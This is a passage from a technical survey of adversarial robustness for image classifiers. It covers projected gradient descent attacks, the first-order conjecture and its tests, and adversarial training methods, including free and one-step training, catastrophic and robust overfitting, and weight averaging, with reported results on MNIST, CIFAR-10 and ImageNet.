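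At zero the gradient is (1, −0.5). FGSM follows its signs all the way to (0.1, −0.1) and gains only 0.03. PGD starts in the same direction, but with a step size of 0.04 it can change course:

| Step | Gradient before the step | Position after the step | Added loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.00, −0.50) | (0.04, −0.04) | 0.041 |
| 2 | (0.52, −0.02) | (0.08, −0.08) | 0.043 |
| 3 | (0.04, 0.46) | (0.10, −0.04) | 0.072 |
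| 4 | (0.52, 0.70) | (0.10, 0.00) | 0.100 |
| 5 | (1.00, 0.70) | (0.10, 0.04) | 0.128 |
| 6 | (1.48, 0.70) | (0.10, 0.08) | 0.156 |
| 7 | (1.96, 0.70) | (0.10, 0.10) | 0.170 |

Recomputing the gradient at each step matters because its second entry changes sign once $d_1$ passes 0.042. FGSM computes the gradient only once, so it keeps lowering $d_2$ when it should be raising it. Projection first takes effect at step 3, which would otherwise have taken $d_1$ to 0.12. Clipping holds $d_1$ at 0.1 while $d_2$ continues to increase, so the search moves along the edge of the square to the best corner.

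PGD can still fail from a bad starting point. At (−0.09, −0.09) the gradient is (−0.08, −1.58), so the first step decreases both coordinates and the projection stops it at (−0.1, −0.1). The gradient there still points out of the square, so the search stays there, with a gain of 0.07. More steps would not help, but another starting point probably would. With very small steps, about 31% of random starting points in this square lead to the worse corner, so the chance that five independent starts all end there is about 0.3%.

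### Choosing the step size and the number of steps

The same example shows how a poor step size can cause problems. With a step of 0.1, the search moves from zero to (0.1, −0.1), where following the gradient returns it to zero, and it repeats this forever. With a step of 0.001, it reaches the best corner but takes 184 steps.

For MNIST, Mądry and colleagues used a radius of 0.3 and 40 steps of 0.01. These steps can move a pixel value by at most 0.4 in total, which is enough to get from the centre of the ball to its edge but not from one edge to the opposite one. For CIFAR-10, they used a radius of 8/255 and steps of 2/255, taking seven steps during training and 20 in their hardest test.

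On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 95.2% clean accuracy, FGSM left 32.7% of the images correctly classified and 20 steps of PGD left 3.5%. Extra steps and restarts had a smaller effect on an MNIST network trained to withstand PGD:

| Attack | Gradient computations per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 98.8% |
| FGSM | 1 | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps, one start | 40 | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps, one start | 100 | 91.8% |
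| PGD, 40 steps, 20 starts | 800 | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 starts | 2,000 | 89.3% |

More steps help the attack less once the perturbation has reached the edge of the ball. The tutorial chapter *From adversarial examples to training robust models* reports a smaller MNIST experiment with a radius of 0.1, in which increasing the steps from 20 to 40 raised a robust network's error only from 2.83% to 2.86%.

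No single setting of the attack is best for every network. Gowal and colleagues report that a common choice, sign steps of about a tenth of the radius, was never the best in their tests on four datasets. They usually start with Adam, an optimizer that adjusts its steps using running averages of past gradients, and cut the step size tenfold halfway through the run and again three quarters of the way through. They suggest tuning these choices with a single starting point, then using the remaining computation for restarts.

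Restarts can matter even for a linear classifier. With three classes, the attacker can succeed by raising the score of either wrong class above that of the correct one, and the two may require opposite changes to the input. If only one wrong class can overtake the correct one within the ball, a search that starts on the wrong side may raise the other's score instead and end at a point that is still classified correctly. Gowal and colleagues simulated a million random linear classifiers with a single input and found that PGD with two starts succeeded in 96.16% of the cases where an attack was possible.

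### The loss landscape

A deep network's loss has many local maxima in the ball, points from which every small permitted move lowers the loss. If the loss varied widely between these maxima, the result of a PGD run would depend mostly on luck. Mądry and colleagues tested whether it did on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using both ordinary networks and networks trained on PGD attacks. They took five test images, started PGD from 100,000 random points in the ball around each one and ran it until the loss levelled off.

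The final losses for each image clustered closely, with no extreme outliers. They were much lower on the PGD-trained networks than on the ordinary ones. In shorter experiments with 20 starts per image, the loss rose in much the same way in each run and levelled off after a few steps.

The runs ended at points about as far apart as random points in the ball, and the perturbations were nearly at right angles to each other. In the MNIST ball, ignoring the limits on pixel values, two random points are typically about 6.9 apart in L2 distance, and opposite corners are 16.8 apart. The loss dipped along the straight line between two maxima but stayed well above the loss at a random point. Some of the successful perturbations pointed partly against the gradient at the original image, so a single step along that gradient could not have found them.

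Mądry and colleagues compared this pattern to the common belief that neural network training works because the many local minima of the training loss have similar values. If the maxima in the ball are also about equally high, an attacker can use almost any of them.

### The first-order conjecture

From these results, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no first-order attacker will find significantly higher maxima of the loss than PGD does. A first-order attacker uses only the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. If the conjecture holds, a network that withstands PGD should withstand every first-order attack, including those not yet invented. It should also withstand black-box attacks, since a black-box attacker has even less information.

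They compared this to how modern cryptography defines security. An attacker with unlimited computing power could break most ciphers, so cryptographers require security only against attackers whose running time grows at most polynomially with the length of the key. Mądry and colleagues proposed similarly limiting attackers to first-order methods in machine learning, where researchers solve the vast majority of optimization problems with gradients.

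The comparison with cryptography is helpful but incomplete. Cryptographers limit the attacker's computation and allow any algorithm within that limit. They can often prove that breaking a system would require solving a problem widely believed to be hard, such as factoring large numbers. The PGD conjecture limits the attacker's information and has no such proof. It also needs an unstated limit on computation, because an attacker who could evaluate the gradient at enough points would eventually find the highest maximum. *From adversarial examples to training robust models* acknowledges more generally that it is hard to define an adversary's "power" precisely.

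Besides the landscape study, the direct evidence for the conjecture was that no other attack on the PGD-trained networks beat the strongest version of PGD. On CIFAR-10, the network was 46.8% accurate under an attack with Carlini and Wagner's loss and 45.8% accurate under PGD. This was not a very independent test, since the attack also used PGD to optimize that loss.

*Most ReLU Networks Suffer from $\ell^2$ Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely, 2020) later gave a mathematical reason why gradient searches succeed so easily on undefended networks. It proves that for most networks with random weights and layers that shrink from input to output, gradient descent with small enough steps finds an adversarial example within an L2 distance proportional to $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of inputs. For a CIFAR-10 image, $1/\sqrt{d}$ is about 1.8%. The theorem does not cover trained networks,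 and it guarantees only that the search finds some adversarial example. It therefore does not establish the conjecture, which concerns how high the loss is at maxima that PGD might miss.

### Testing the conjecture

Clustered losses show that PGD gives consistent results, but a higher maximum could still exist, because PGD finds a maximum only if it starts somewhere from which the gradient leads there. If a higher maximum attracted 0.003% of the starting points, 100,000 random starts would find it with a probability of about 95%. The study therefore makes it unlikely that a higher maximum attracts a larger share than this, but it provides little evidence about maxima that attract a smaller share.

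In high dimensions, even a wide region can take up a tiny share of the volume. A box that spans 99% of the ball's width in each of the 3,072 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image fills only about $4 \times 10^{-14}$ of the ball, so 100,000 random starts would almost certainly all miss it. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that isolated, much higher maxima might exist, but expected first-order methods to have trouble finding them.

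Wang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Gradient-based Attacks with Symbolic Intervals*, found such maxima. Their "interval attack" calculates bounds on the network's output over a region around the current point, follows the slope of those bounds towards a promising area, and then runs ordinary PGD from there. The team repeated the study of 100,000 starts on two MNIST images where PGD had failed and the interval attack had succeeded. PGD again found no misclassification, and its losses clustered between 0 and 1. The interval attack succeeded from more than 50,000 of the starts.

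Wang and colleagues chose the two images for this property, so the experiment does not show how common such images are, but it does show that tightly clustered PGD losses can coexist with much higher maxima. They concluded that PGD is not the ultimate first-order attack. It is debatable whether their own attack is first-order, since calculating the bounds takes more information about the network than the gradient at a point. This hardly matters for security, because a white-box attacker has the weights anyway and plain PGD reached the higher maxima once it had a better starting point.

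On a larger sample of 1,024 test images, the interval attack fooled Mądry's released MNIST network 11.6% of the time, compared with 7.2% for PGD. Much of that gap probably comes from a weak version of PGD, since Mądry's own PGD test, with 100 steps and 20 starts, had found errors on 10.7% of the full test set.

For small networks, PGD can be compared with the exact answer. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, used the fact that many networks consist of units that are either on, passing their input through unchanged, or off, outputting zero. Once the on-off pattern is fixed, the network is linear. Their solver searches over the possible patterns and rules out most of them without checking each one. Given enough time, it either finds an adversarial example for each image or proves that none exists.

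On a small PGD-trained MNIST network with a radius of 0.1, PGD found errors on 9.03% of the test images. The exact figure was 9.74%, so PGD missed 71 vulnerable images out of 10,000. The gap was wider at larger radii. The next table covers four networks of the same design, each trained for its own radius using provable bounds instead of PGD.

| L-infinity radius | Error found by PGD | Exact error |
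|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.11% | 4.38% |
| 0.2 | 9.54% | 10.68% |
| 0.3 | 22.70% | 25.79% |
| 0.4 | 39.22% | 48.98% |

PGD was much more likely to fail on an image if the nearest adversarial example lay close to the edge of the ball, in which case the network misclassifies only a small part of the ball. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks*, also searched over on-off patterns and found adversarial examples where existing attacks on the input had failed. These results show that PGD misses some adversarial examples, but not whether another attack limited to gradients would have found them. They are therefore stronger evidence against PGD as an exact measurement than against the conjecture itself.

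The best evidence for the conjecture comes from attacking the networks that Mądry's group released as a public challenge with far more computation. On MNIST, PGD with 100 steps and 50 starts had reduced accuracy to 89.62%. Gowal and colleagues tuned the attack and ran 1,000 steps from each of 1,800 starts. This took 360 times as many gradient computations and reduced accuracy to 88.21%. On CIFAR-10, PGD with 20 steps and 10 starts had reduced accuracy to 45.21%. Gowal and colleagues used a variant that targets each wrong class in turn, with 1,000 times as many gradient computations, and reduced accuracy to 44.03%.

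Ordinary PGD gave nearly the right average for these two networks, even though it was wrong about some individual images. Both had been trained on PGD attacks, which tends to leave the loss smooth enough for gradients to be informative. On a network that masks its gradients, thousands of PGD runs can end at similar losses because they all got stuck.

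## 2017 to 2020: training networks on projected gradient descent attacks

Mądry and colleagues also used PGD as a defence, by training networks on the images that the attack found. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, this gave robustness that training on one-step attacks had not. The main drawback was the extra computation, since every weight update required several more passes through the network. Within three years, researchers had developed versions that needed less computation and had found two kinds of overfitting that are rare in ordinary training.

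### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for weights with a low average loss on the data. Adversarial training looks for weights with a low average worst-case loss:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big] .$$

The inner maximization is the attacker's problem from the previous section, and the outer minimization is the defender's. The defender chooses the weights first, and the attacker responds with full knowledge of them. Because the maximum is inside the average, the attacker solves a separate problem for each image.

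Mądry and colleagues trace this kind of objective to Abraham Wald, a statistician who proposed in the 1940s that a decision-maker should minimize the maximum risk. Researchers in robust optimization, a branch of applied mathematics, later developed the idea for problems with uncertain data. They look for a solution that works reasonably well for every value the data might take within a given set. In adversarial training, the uncertain data are the pixels and the set is the epsilon ball.

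If the inner maximum of the training objective is below $\ln 2$ for an image, no allowed perturbation can change the network's answer. PGD finds only a lower bound on this maximum, so a PGD result below $\ln 2$ does not prove that no such perturbation exists.

Two earlier groups had used similar objectives with one-step attacks. One reported 70% accuracy on MNIST at a radius of 0.7, but had tested its network only against FGSM. Mądry and colleagues pointed out that this accuracy was impossible against a competent attacker, who could turn every image into the same uniform grey square at that radius.

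### One training iteration

For CIFAR-10, one update of the weights works as follows:

1. Draw a batch of labelled training images, often 128 of them.
2. Pick a random starting perturbation in the epsilon ball around each image.
3. Hold the weights fixed and run seven PGD steps of 2/255 on each image, with a budget of 8/255.
4. Compute the loss on the attacked images, using the labels of the originals.
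5. Hold the perturbations fixed, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights and take one step downhill.
6. Discard the perturbations and draw the next batch.

With $B$ images in the batch and a learning rate of $\eta$, the update in step 5 is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \frac{\eta}{B} \sum_{i=1}^{B} \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x_i + \delta_i, y_i) .$$

Mądry and colleagues trained the network only on attacked images, whereas the 2014 method used an equal mix of clean and attacked ones. They ran PGD from a single random start during training, because each image gets a new random start each time it is used again.

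### Danskin's theorem

Step 5 treats each perturbation as a constant, although the worst perturbation depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimization from 1967, gives conditions under which this shortcut is correct. Let $\phi(\theta)$ be the worst-case loss on one image:

$$\phi(\theta) = \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) .$$

If the loss is differentiable in the weights, its gradient is continuous, and a single perturbation $\delta^*$ attains the maximum, then

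$$\nabla \phi(\theta) = \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x + \delta^*, y) .$$

The attacker's perturbation already maximizes the loss within the ball, so adjusting it after a tiny change in the weights would increase the loss by almost nothing. The defender can therefore hold the perturbation fixed when computing the gradient.

For example, suppose a model has one weight $\theta$ and a loss of $\theta\delta$, where the perturbation $\delta$ is between −1 and 1. The attacker chooses $\delta = 1$ when the weight is positive and $\delta = -1$ when it is negative, so the worst-case loss is $|\theta|$. At $\theta = 0.5$, holding $\delta$ at 1 gives a gradient of 1, which is also the slope of $|\theta|$ at that point.

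Real networks do not meet all the theorem's conditions. Many contain units such as ReLUs, whose slope changes abruptly, so the loss is not differentiable everywhere. Mądry and colleagues considered this harmless because the problematic points have zero total volume, so training should almost never land exactly on one.

A more serious problem is that PGD may not find the maximum. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) states that the theorem therefore does not strictly apply. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) states that a poor inner solution can give a gradient of zero, which stops training. In the one-weight example, an attack that returned $\delta = 0$ would stop training at every value of the weight. Mądry and colleagues argued that a local maximum is still the true maximum of some smaller region, so the update at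 least reduces the loss at the adversarial example that PGD found.

A training step can also go wrong when several perturbations tie for the highest loss. Mądry and colleagues stated that moving against the gradient at any maximizer lowers the worst-case loss if the gradient is not zero. The one-weight example shows that this is false. At $\theta = 0$ every perturbation gives the same loss, so the attack may return $\delta = 1$, whose gradient is 1. The update then makes the weight negative, the attacker switches to $\delta = -1$, and the worst-case loss rises. They proved that moving along the gradient raises the worst-case loss, which does not imply that moving the opposite way lowers it.

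*Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes a 2023 correction to this argument. The proposed remedy finds several adversarial examples for each image and combines their gradients into one direction that lowers the loss on all of them where possible. Near-ties may well be common, since the experiments with 100,000 starts found many separate maxima of similar height. However, the loss on attacked training images fell steadily in Mądry's experiments on both datasets, so the case for using a single perturbation rests more on experiment than on the theorem.

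### The first results

The MNIST network had two convolutional layers, which apply small filters across the image, followed by one large layer. Trained normally, it classified 99.2% of clean test digits correctly but only 6.4% under FGSM with a radius of 0.3. After PGD training, it reached 98.8% on clean digits and 89.3% under the strongest PGD test.

On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained a standard residual network and a version with layers ten times as wide. The table gives each network's accuracy with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

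| Network and training | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width, ordinary | 92.7% | 27.5% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| Standard width, FGSM | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Standard width, PGD | 79.4% | 51.7% | 47.1% | 43.7% |
| Wide, ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| Wide, FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wide, PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

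PGD training raised the wide network's accuracy under the 20-step attack from 3.5% to 45.8% and lowered its clean accuracy by 7.9 points. FGSM training gave no protection against PGD, and the network it produced was more accurate on FGSM images than on clean ones, which is a sign of label leaking.

Attacks without access to the network's weights were much weaker. The wide robust network was 64.2% accurate against 7-step PGD perturbations made on a separately trained copy of it, and 86.0% accurate, barely below its clean accuracy, against those made on an ordinary network.

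The MNIST network owed some of its robustness to thresholding, which suits black-and-white digits. It used only three of the 32 filters in its first layer, each with a single nonzero weight. These filters set every pixel below some threshold to zero, so small changes to dark pixels had no effect. Mądry and colleagues tried to build such features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, but PGD still fooled it on every test image. The pixels in CIFAR-10 photographs don't divide cleanly into black and white, which may partly explain why robustness on that dataset was so much lower. The MNIST network's accuracy also fell sharply at radii slightly above the 0.3 used in training.

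### Why small networks collapsed

Robust classification needs a larger network than standard classification. A straight line that separates two groups of points may still cut through the squares of allowed perturbations around them, and separating the squares can require a much more complicated boundary.

Mądry's group tested this on MNIST with a series of networks, doubling the size each time. The smallest had two filters in its first layer and four in its second. Small networks learned to classify digits accurately under ordinary training, but under PGD training they predicted the same digit for every image. A network that ignores its input and gives each of the ten digits a probability of 10% has a cross-entropy loss of $\ln 10$, or about 2.30, which no attacker can raise. An accurate but fragile network can have a much higher loss under attack, which helps explain why a network too small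 to be both accurate and robust learns to ignore the image.

On CIFAR-10, extra width mainly helped clean accuracy. PGD training lowered clean accuracy by 13.3 points for the standard network and 7.9 points for the wide one. After this training, the two networks' accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack differed by only 2.1 points.

### The cost of each update

An ordinary update takes one forward pass, which computes the loss, and one backward pass, which computes the gradient with respect to the weights. Each PGD step also needs a forward and a backward pass, this time to get the gradient with respect to the pixels. With $K$ attack steps, an update therefore takes $K + 1$ pairs of passes:

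$$\frac{\text{cost of PGD training}}{\text{cost of ordinary training}} \approx K + 1 .$$

Compared with standard training, each weight update takes 2 times as many forward-backward passes with FGSM, 8 times as many with the CIFAR-10 recipe and 41 times as many with the 40-step MNIST recipe. The perturbations cannot be saved and reused, because they are computed for the current weights, which change at the next update.

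Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) found in *Adversarial Training for Free!* that a wide CIFAR-10 network took 780 minutes to train with ordinary training and 5,418 minutes, almost four days, with 7-step PGD training. PGD training on ImageNet required more computing power than most laboratories had. A group led by Cihang Xie had used 128 GPUs to train an ImageNet network on 30-step attacks, which took 31 times as much computation as ordinary training.

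### Free adversarial training

Backpropagation can compute the weight gradient and the pixel gradient in the same backward pass. PGD training computes them separately because it finishes the perturbation before updating the weights. Shafahi and colleagues' method, free adversarial training, uses each backward pass to update both the weights and the perturbation.

A single pass gives only one attack step, so the method repeats each batch $m$ times in a row. In each repetition, it moves the perturbation by a full step of $\epsilon$, clips it to the ball and updates the weights. The perturbation then becomes the starting point for the next batch, even though its images are different. To keep the total computation the same, the method trains for $1/m$ as many epochs.

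With eight repetitions, the CIFAR-10 network took 785 minutes to train and reached 86.0% clean accuracy and 46.3% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack with ten restarts. The network trained with 7-step PGD took about seven times as long and reached 87.3% and 45.5%. Fewer repetitions gave higher clean accuracy but less robustness. With two, the network reached 91.5% and 33.4%.

On ImageNet, free training took about two days on four GPUs. At a budget of 2/255, a network trained with four repetitions had an accuracy of 64.4% on clean images and 43.4% under 100-step PGD. At 4/255, free training was faster than 2-step PGD training but less accurate. It reached 60.2% clean and 31.8% robust accuracy in 3,016 minutes, while 2-step PGD training reached 64.1% and 36.3% in 10,435 minutes. A deeper network trained with the free method nearly matched 2-step PGD training on both measures. It took about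 2.4 times as long to train as the smaller network, or about 70% of the time for 2-step PGD training.

### One step from a random start

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, asked why free training worked when FGSM training did not, since both take full-sized single steps. They noticed that free training starts each attack from a leftover perturbation, whereas FGSM starts from the original image. They therefore ran FGSM from a random point in the ball:

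$$\delta = \Pi\Big( \eta + \alpha \, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x + \eta, y)\big) \Big), \qquad \eta_i \sim \text{Uniform}(-\epsilon, \epsilon) .$$

Here $\eta$ is the random start and $\Pi$ is the projection onto the ball. Each update takes two pairs of passes.

Wong and colleagues also borrowed two general methods for faster training. One raises the learning rate steadily and then lowers it, which reduces the number of passes through the dataset. The other does much of the arithmetic at half the usual precision. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results with both methods, measured against 50-step PGD with ten restarts at 8/255.

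| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12.4 |
| FGSM, random start, step 8/255 | 85.3% | 44.0% | 12.3 |
| FGSM, random start, step 10/255 | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12.2 |
| FGSM, random start, step 16/255 | 86.1% | 0.0% | 12.1 |
| Free, 8 repetitions | 78.4% | 46.2% | 20.9 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 82.5% | 50.7% | 68.8 |

Wong and colleagues concluded that one-step training was as effective as PGD training. One-step training matched the robust accuracy of Mądry's original network, but PGD training was 4.6 points better when both used the same faster recipe.

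Most of the time saved came from general methods for speeding up training rather than the one-step attack. Mądry's public code took 4,966 minutes on the same hardware. PGD training reached 45% robust accuracy in 17.5 minutes with a different network, half-precision arithmetic, and 10 passes through the data instead of 205, while one-step training reached the same accuracy in 6.3 minutes.

The saving on ImageNet was larger. At a radius of 2/255, one-step training took 12 hours and free training took 52. Both reached about 43% robust accuracy, though the one-step network's clean accuracy was 3.5 points lower. Wong and colleagues also used the exact solver that Tjeng's group had developed to confirm that one-step training made small MNIST networks robust. At a radius of 0.1, the exact robust accuracy was 96.8% after one-step training and 96.7% after PGD training.

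### Catastrophic overfitting

During one-step training, a network that has been gaining robustness can lose all of it within about one pass through the data, while its accuracy on one-step attacks jumps. Wong and colleagues named this catastrophic overfitting and suggested that it had caused earlier attempts at FGSM training to fail.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tracked it on a CIFAR-10 network trained with plain FGSM at 8/255. Around the 23rd pass through the data, test accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. To see what had changed, they measured how well the pixel gradient at the original image agrees with the gradient at a random point $x + \eta$ in the ball:

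$$\text{gradient alignment} = \mathbb{E}\Big[ \cos\big( \nabla_x L(\theta, x, y), \; \nabla_x L(\theta, x + \eta, y) \big) \Big] .$$

An alignment of 1 means that the gradient points the same way throughout the ball, so FGSM finds the worst perturbation exactly. If the alignment is near 0, the gradient at the image doesn't predict the loss elsewhere in the ball. During the collapse, the alignment dropped from 0.95 to 0.05.

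One-step training works at first because a network with random initial weights has well-aligned gradients. But training tests only one point, at the end of a long step, so the loss surface can later become distorted in a way that makes the attack produce only weak perturbations, a problem Tramèr's group had described in 2017. The training loss then stays low, so training does not correct the network's errors elsewhere in the ball.

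A single filter can cause this collapse. Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw it in a one-layer network with four filters, where one filter had become an edge detector that greatly amplified small noise. Setting that filter's weights to zero raised the gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not find individual filters responsible in deeper networks.

### Why the random start helps

Wong and colleagues thought that random starts worked by exposing the network to more varied perturbations than plain FGSM, which moves every pixel value by exactly $\epsilon$ except where clipping to the valid range reduces the change. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training on 10-step PGD attacks that they forced to the corners of the ball. These perturbations were no more varied in size than FGSM's, yet the network reached 50.6% robust accuracy, compared with 50.5% for normal PGD training.

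Their own explanation was that a random start makes the perturbation shorter, because the step often undoes part of the random move and clipping removes some of the rest. For a step of $1.25\epsilon$ in $n$ dimensions, the average L2 length is at most about $0.89\,\epsilon\sqrt{n}$, compared with $\epsilon\sqrt{n}$ for FGSM. At 8/255, this is about the length of a perturbation that moves every value by 7/255. A linear approximation is more accurate over a shorter distance, so the gradient is more reliable. With early stopping in both runs, plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 and no random start reached 45.4% robust accuracy, almost the same as the 45.6% with a random start.

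With shorter steps, the problem still occurs, but at a larger perturbation budget. On CIFAR-10, the random start raised the largest workable budget from 6/255 to 9/255, but robust accuracy fell to zero at 10/255. On ImageNet at 6/255, training with random starts did even worse than plain FGSM, with robust accuracy of 0.1% compared with 20.6%. The ImageNet figures come from single runs, so the difference may be partly due to chance.

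### Remedies for catastrophic overfitting

The simplest remedy is to detect the collapse and stop training. Wong and colleagues ran a 5-step PGD attack on one batch of training images after each pass through the data and stopped when accuracy against this attack suddenly dropped. A network trained with plain FGSM and stopped this way had 38.9% robust accuracy, but stopping so early left its clean accuracy at 71.1%.

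Andriushchenko and Flammarion instead added a penalty called GradAlign to the loss. The penalty is a multiple of one minus the gradient alignment. The table compares GradAlign with other methods on CIFAR-10, without early stopping.

| Training | Clean, 8/255 | Robust, 8/255 | Clean, 16/255 | Robust, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 85.2% | 0.0% | 73.8% | 0.0% |
| FGSM, random start | 84.3% | 45.1% | 72.2% | 0.0% |
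| FGSM with GradAlign | 81.0% | 47.6% | 58.5% | 28.9% |
| Free, 8 repetitions | 77.9% | 45.9% | 48.1% | 0.0% |
| PGD, 2 steps | 82.2% | 48.4% | 68.7% | 9.9% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 81.9% | 50.0% | 60.3% | 33.2% |

GradAlign prevented the collapse at both budgets, but it made FGSM training about three times slower, because penalizing a gradient means differentiating it again. At 8/255, 2-step PGD training was faster than GradAlign and produced slightly more robust networks. GradAlign was worth the extra computation mainly at large budgets, where 2-step PGD collapsed in some runs. Even there, AutoAttack reduced the GradAlign network's robust accuracy from 28.9% to 20.6%.

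Later methods try to get the same benefit for less computation. Some add more random noise before the step and stop clipping the result. Others change the training loss. The bound that You and Lee derived in 2025 keeps the one-step attack but replaces the loss on the attacked image with an upper limit on it. With $f(x)$ for the vector of logits and $L(f(x))$ for the loss they give, the new loss is

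$$L(f(x)) + \big(f(x+\delta) - f(x)\big)^{\!\top} \nabla_f L(f(x)) + \tfrac{1}{4}\,\|f(x+\delta) - f(x)\|_2^2 .$$

The first term is the clean loss, and the last penalizes any change in the logits, even changes that don't raise the loss. The gradient in the middle term has a simple formula, so it needs no extra backward pass. However, the method needs the logits of the clean image, which one-step training from a random start does not compute. One version starts with this loss and gradually shifts to the ordinary adversarial loss, because an upper bound can overestimate the loss too much once the network is fairly robust.

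Another approach varies the step size. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) tested a collapsed network with steps of different sizes along the direction of its FGSM attack. The network classified images well after a step of 6/255 but badly after a step of only 2/255. It had learned to withstand attacks of particular sizes, a problem they called epsilon overfitting.

Their method compares the gradient at the start of the attack step with the gradient at the end. The second gradient costs almost nothing extra, because the weight update already runs a backward pass on the attacked image. In one run, this comparison began to signal trouble about 50 batches before FGSM and PGD accuracy visibly diverged. The method then draws a random step size for each pixel value, up to a limit of

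$$\alpha^* = \min\!\left(\alpha_{\max}, \; \frac{\alpha_0}{1 - v}\right),$$

where $v$ is a running average of the slope at the end of the step divided by the slope at the start. If the slope has halved over a step of $\alpha_0$, a parabola would peak at $2\alpha_0$, and the formula sets the limit there. When the loss surface bends more sharply, $v$ falls and the steps become shorter. Teymourian and colleagues report that this prevented collapse across several datasets and network designs without retuning.

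Adversarial training of large pretrained networks takes a lot of memory as well as time. Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, found that 5% of the weights in a vision transformer accounted for 67.7% of the accumulated gradient during adversarial training. Setting those weights to zero in a trained network cut its robust accuracy from 43.6% to 3.7%, while zeroing a random 5% cut it only to 39.5%. Updating only the important weights saved memory and matched or beat full training on that transformer. It did not reduce computation, because the method still runs multi-step PGD and computes the full gradient.

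### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that during full PGD training, robust accuracy on test images jumps when the learning rate first drops, peaks soon afterwards and then declines, while robust accuracy on training images continues to rise. They called this robust overfitting. In ordinary deep learning, by contrast, researchers usually train for as long as they can, because accuracy on test images tends to keep improving or level off.

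The table gives robust test accuracy under 10-step PGD, both at its peak and averaged over the last five passes through the data. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

| Dataset | L-infinity budget | Peak | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
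| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

The ImageNet figure fluctuated widely in the last few passes, but the decline was clear on every dataset. It also occurred with L2 attacks, where CIFAR-10 accuracy fell from 71.6% to 68.9%. *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training* (2022) reports the same pattern, with robust test accuracy starting to fall around the 100th pass.

Robust overfitting is separate from catastrophic overfitting. In catastrophic overfitting, the attack used in training stops working, so PGD defeats the network even on its training images. In robust overfitting, the training attack still works and the network learns to withstand it, but only on the training images. GradAlign prevents catastrophic overfitting but did not prevent robust overfitting.

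Rice and colleagues found that wider networks had higher robust accuracy both at its peak and at the end of training, but accuracy still fell between the two. Lowering the learning rate more gradually made the decline smoother but did not prevent it, and also lowered the peak.

### Early stopping

The most effective simple remedy was to use the version of the network from around the time its robust accuracy peaked. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images, measured robust accuracy on them during training and kept the version that did best. Its robust test accuracy was 53.1%, compared with 53.3% for the best version they could have picked by looking at the test images.

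Early stopping also accounted for much of the apparent progress since 2017. TRADES, a 2019 training loss that balances clean and robust accuracy, had reported 56.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, which looked like a large improvement over PGD training. Rice and colleagues found that this result depended on stopping early. When they reproduced it, robust accuracy fell from 55.9% to 49.4% as training continued. Plain PGD training with early stopping reached 57.7% on the same network and against the same attack. Rice and colleagues used the test set to choose the stopping points for the 55.9% and 57.7% results, so both are slightly optimistic, though the experiment with separate images suggests that the effect is small.

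Standard methods against overfitting did less well than early stopping. Training to the end with cutout, which blanks out part of each image, gave 51.2% robust accuracy. Mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels, gave 50.9%, and penalties on large weights gave 47.0% at best. Only combining early stopping with extra unlabelled images clearly beat early stopping alone.

### Averaging and perturbing the weights

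Another approach is to average the weights over the course of training. After each update, the method moves a second set of weights $\theta'$ slightly towards the current ones:

$$\theta' \leftarrow \tau \theta' + (1 - \tau)\,\theta .$$

*Improving Robust Generalization by Direct PAC-Bayesian Bound Minimization* (2022) gives 0.995 as a common value of $\tau$, which means averaging over roughly the last 200 updates. Only the averaged network is used after training.

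In *Adversarial Training with Stochastic Weight Average*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2020) chose weight averaging as a substitute for an ensemble, a group of networks whose predictions are combined, because it takes less computation. Training several robust networks takes a great deal of computation, and it is unclear whether the training attack should target one network or the whole group, since an attack on either is too weak against the other.

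Weight averaging raises robust accuracy and reduces robust overfitting but does not prevent it. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021) found that averaged weights also became less robust late in training, as overfitted weights made up a growing share of the average. Early stopping therefore remains useful when weights are averaged.

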